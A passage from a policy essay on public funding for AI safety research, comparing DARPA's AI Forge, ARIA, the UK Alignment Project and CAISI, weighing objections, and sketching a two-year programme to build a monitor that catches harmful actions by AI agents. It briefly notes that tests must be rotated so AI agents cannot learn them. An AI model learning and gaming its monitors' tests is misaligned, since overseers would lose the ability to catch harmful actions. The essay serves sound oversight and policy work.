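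The next difficulty is getting the results used, which Azoulay and colleagues consider especially hard without a public customer. AI safety has an advantage over energy here, because software needs no factory and a company could add a new monitor to all its products within weeks. But a handful of companies control the most capable models, and each may reject a method that slows its product. The armed forces could require such methods in the systems they buy, and a regulator could require them of every company.

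Outside researchers also need access to the models. AI Forge offers cloud computing and credits for using companies' models, according to GovSignals' *About AI Forge*. Credits are enough for studying a model's behaviour, but many interpretability researchers need to see the calculations inside it, which ordinary paid access doesn't allow. They can study models that developers have published in full, but may miss problems that appear only in the strongest private ones. A programme could require participating companies to give researchers internal access, at least in a secure facility.

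AI Forge's rules also exclude many possible applicants. Only US universities and military academies can apply, and the lead researcher must be a citizen or permanent resident. ARIA, by contrast, has funded independent researchers. Each institution can submit only one proposal per round to AI Forge, so a university with four good safety groups has to choose between them before DARPA sees any of their ideas.

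### Four objections

Some AI researchers worry that safety grants will make AI more capable. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues found that scores on many safety tests rise with a model's general ability, so developers can present ordinary progress as progress on safety. A well-known example of safety work that made AI more capable is training models on people's ratings of their answers. Paul Christiano and others developed this method partly for safety, and it later helped make ChatGPT a commercial success. Christiano's defence, which is plausible but hard to check, is that companies would soon have found similar methods anyway and that the work was still worth doing for safety.

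Public funders can make the problem worse by promising both safety and more capable AI. NSF quotes one of its officials saying that AI Forge will "propel advancements in AI capabilities". A safety programme could instead favour work with little commercial use and test whether each method improves a model's performance on ordinary tasks. It could still fund some useful methods that also improve products, but the agency would see the trade-off before paying for more work.

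A second group of critics thinks companies support research to avoid regulation. Rodrigo Ochigame, a former researcher at the MIT Media Lab, made this argument about AI ethics in The Intercept in 2019. OpenAI's conduct in 2024 gives some support to the suspicion. In August it opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models, saying such rules should be federal. In October it signed the letter asking Congress to authorise the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2026 it published its own plan for a federal framework, which *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines provision by provision. Since a company can want some rules and still prefer weak ones, legislators can ask a company that supports research funding whether it also supports binding audits, and which ones.

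Public money may also replace what companies would have spent. The biochemist Terence Kealey has long argued that government research funding drives out private funding. The evidence is mixed. In a 2000 literature review by the economists Paul David, Bronwyn Hall and Andrew Toole, about a third of the studies found that public money replaced private money. DARPA hopes instead that AI Forge will reduce the risk of these research directions enough for companies to invest in them. Public money is most likely to replace private money when a grant pays for work a company needs anyway, such as stopping its chatbot from insulting customers, and less likely to when the grant pays for a method that a company can't sell or would rather not use.

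Even if companies keep spending, the same few experts may end up doing the work at higher pay. The economist Austan Goolsbee found in 1998 that much of the increase in US government research spending went into scientists' wages. This is a reason to fund doctoral students and people from other fields, and to increase the budget gradually.

The last objection is that advocates may gain from the policies they promote. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to win regulations that would favour it over smaller companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the California law the company had supported exempted smaller developers. Foundations face similar suspicion. Politico reported in 2023 that Open Philanthropy was paying for AI policy staff in Congress and federal agencies, and its main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, had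 invested in Anthropic. Bill Gates was in a similar position when he campaigned for energy research while backing TerraPower.

These interests matter when money or rules benefit particular firms, or when companies help design the tests, though they don't make the advocates wrong about the risks. On its *AI Forge* web page, DARPA offers AI companies the chance to "help shape the verification infrastructure" that may later be used to decide whether their products are safe enough to buy. Advocates should publish their funders and investments, and someone with no stake in the companies should set the tests.

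### Faster routes than a new agency

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wrote that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless governments or companies deliberately slowed down. A campaign that started that month and took as long as the one for ARPA-E would lead to its first grants in late 2030.

| Route | Start | Result | Time |
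|---|---|---|---|
| ARPA-E, from the Academies' proposal | October 2005 | First grants, October 2009 | 4 years |
| ARPA-E, from its call for proposals | April 2009 | First grants, October 2009 | 6 months |
| Alignment Project, from its launch | July 2025 | First grants, February 2026 | Nearly 7 months |
| AI Forge, from the White House plan that called for it | July 2025 | No active projects by August 2026 | Over a year |

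Once funded, the Alignment Project chose projects no faster than ARPA-E did. It saved time because the British institute already existed and didn't need a new law. Using existing agencies doesn't guarantee speed, however. For AI Forge, three agencies had to agree on a plan and set up a forum with a nonprofit to run it.

The quickest way to fund more research may be to pay for good proposals that have already been reviewed. *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams* (Griffin, 2026) reports that the Alignment Project's first round drew applicants from 466 institutions. The British institute turned down 41 shortlisted applicants. Giving each of them an average grant would cost about £18 million, or 15 per cent of the extra money Britain promised the institute in October. Some of the 41 may not deserve a grant, but the institute has already reviewed their proposals and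 could decide within weeks.

CAISI could also use more money, though it would struggle to grow tenfold in a year. It would have to compete with AI companies for staff, and the House bill caps the number of technical experts it can hire. Obernolte proposed lifting the cap but withdrew that amendment too.

If the forecasters are right, a new agency would arrive about three years after the change it was meant to prepare for. It would have a couple of years to work if the change came five years later than they expect. Some research would still be useful after AI can do the best researchers' jobs, but the money might then go mostly to computing power and independent checks, and less to salaries. An existing body with a flexible budget could shift its spending more easily than an agency whose plan Congress had fixed years before.

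### One possible programme

The design below is for a two-year US programme to develop the monitor described earlier, which would stop 95 per cent of harmful actions with at most one false alarm per 10,000 harmless ones. NSF or DARPA would run the programme, and CAISI would supervise the testing. The figures are illustrative.

| Item | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| 12 staff, including three program directors | $4m |
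| 12 research teams at $1.5m each | $18m |
| Computing power and access to models | $14m |
| An independent team to attack and test the monitors | $8m |
| Reserve for expanding the best projects | $6m |
| **Total** | **$50m** |

The $1.5 million for each team is the maximum that AI Forge allowed for a 12-month project in its first round. Each program director would manage four teams. Universities, nonprofits and independent researchers could apply, and participating companies would have to provide access to their models.

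The testing team would hide harmful actions among ordinary ones and keep the tests secret from the researchers. The team would need to run about 30,000 harmless actions without a false alarm to be 95 per cent confident that a monitor meets the false-alarm limit. It would change the tests regularly so that neither the researchers nor the AI agents could learn them.

The programme also needs a stopping rule. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI TA1.2 & TA1.3 Programme Solicitation Call* (2025) offered £14.2 million to between three and six teams for projects of up to 30 months, with a decision after 12 months on whether to continue. Here, a team would continue after a year only if its monitor caught 80 per cent of the hidden harmful actions with at most one false alarm per 1,000 harmless ones. The whole programme would end if any of these was true:

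- Fewer than three teams had passed.
- Companies already sold or gave away a monitor that worked as well.
- No AI company or government agency had agreed to try the best one.

The programme could also help improve the ARPA model. Azoulay and colleagues suggest that agencies vary how often they review projects and measure the effect, so the directors could randomly assign six teams to monthly reviews and six to quarterly reviews. With 12 teams, this comparison would detect only a very large difference, but later programmes could add to the data.

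### Regulation, research or both

The same advocates could work on regulation instead. On 23 July 2026 Obernolte, Trahan and four other members of both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act, only seven weeks after publishing the larger draft it came from, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. Under the bill, the government would license private organisations to check the safety plans of the largest AI developers. Companies that broke its rules could pay up to $1 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). A single violation lasting a year could cost up to $365 million, seven times the yearly budget of the programme above.

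The economic argument for regulating AI is the same as for regulating pollution. An AI company gains little from a safety method that mainly protects people who aren't its customers, however cheap researchers make it. A rule would give the company a reason to use the method. It would also make AI companies pay more of the cost, which would answer the objection that taxpayers are subsidising them. King's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* supports the act partly because it leaves technical standards out of the law, so verifiers can change them as AI improves.

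But verifiers need tests that work. DARPA says today's standard tests don't credibly predict how AI agents perform in real use, so a verifier who relied on them could approve a dangerous model. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues for independent checks on AI developers, but says the government must carry them out at first because no private market for them exists yet. CAISI could hardly do that for every major developer on $10 million a year. Research and regulation are both needed, because companies could ignore research that no rule required them to use, and rules could require checks that nobody knows how to do.

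Advocates who want both funding and regulation should probably keep them in separate bills. The Great American AI Act draft combined $100 million for CAISI with audits, but members might oppose it solely because it would also override many state AI laws. The House committee approved the smaller CAISI bill unanimously. Similarly, Congress kept funding ARPA-E after the Senate's climate bill failed in 2010.

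Advocates would still have to divide their time between separate bills, and a charity's lobbying limit covers both budgets and regulation. A charity could ask appropriators for more money for AI Forge or CAISI fairly cheaply, because both already exist and have supporters in Congress. It could then spend most of its allowance on regulation, where opposition is likely to be stronger and one law would affect far more spending by AI companies than a $50 million research programme could.
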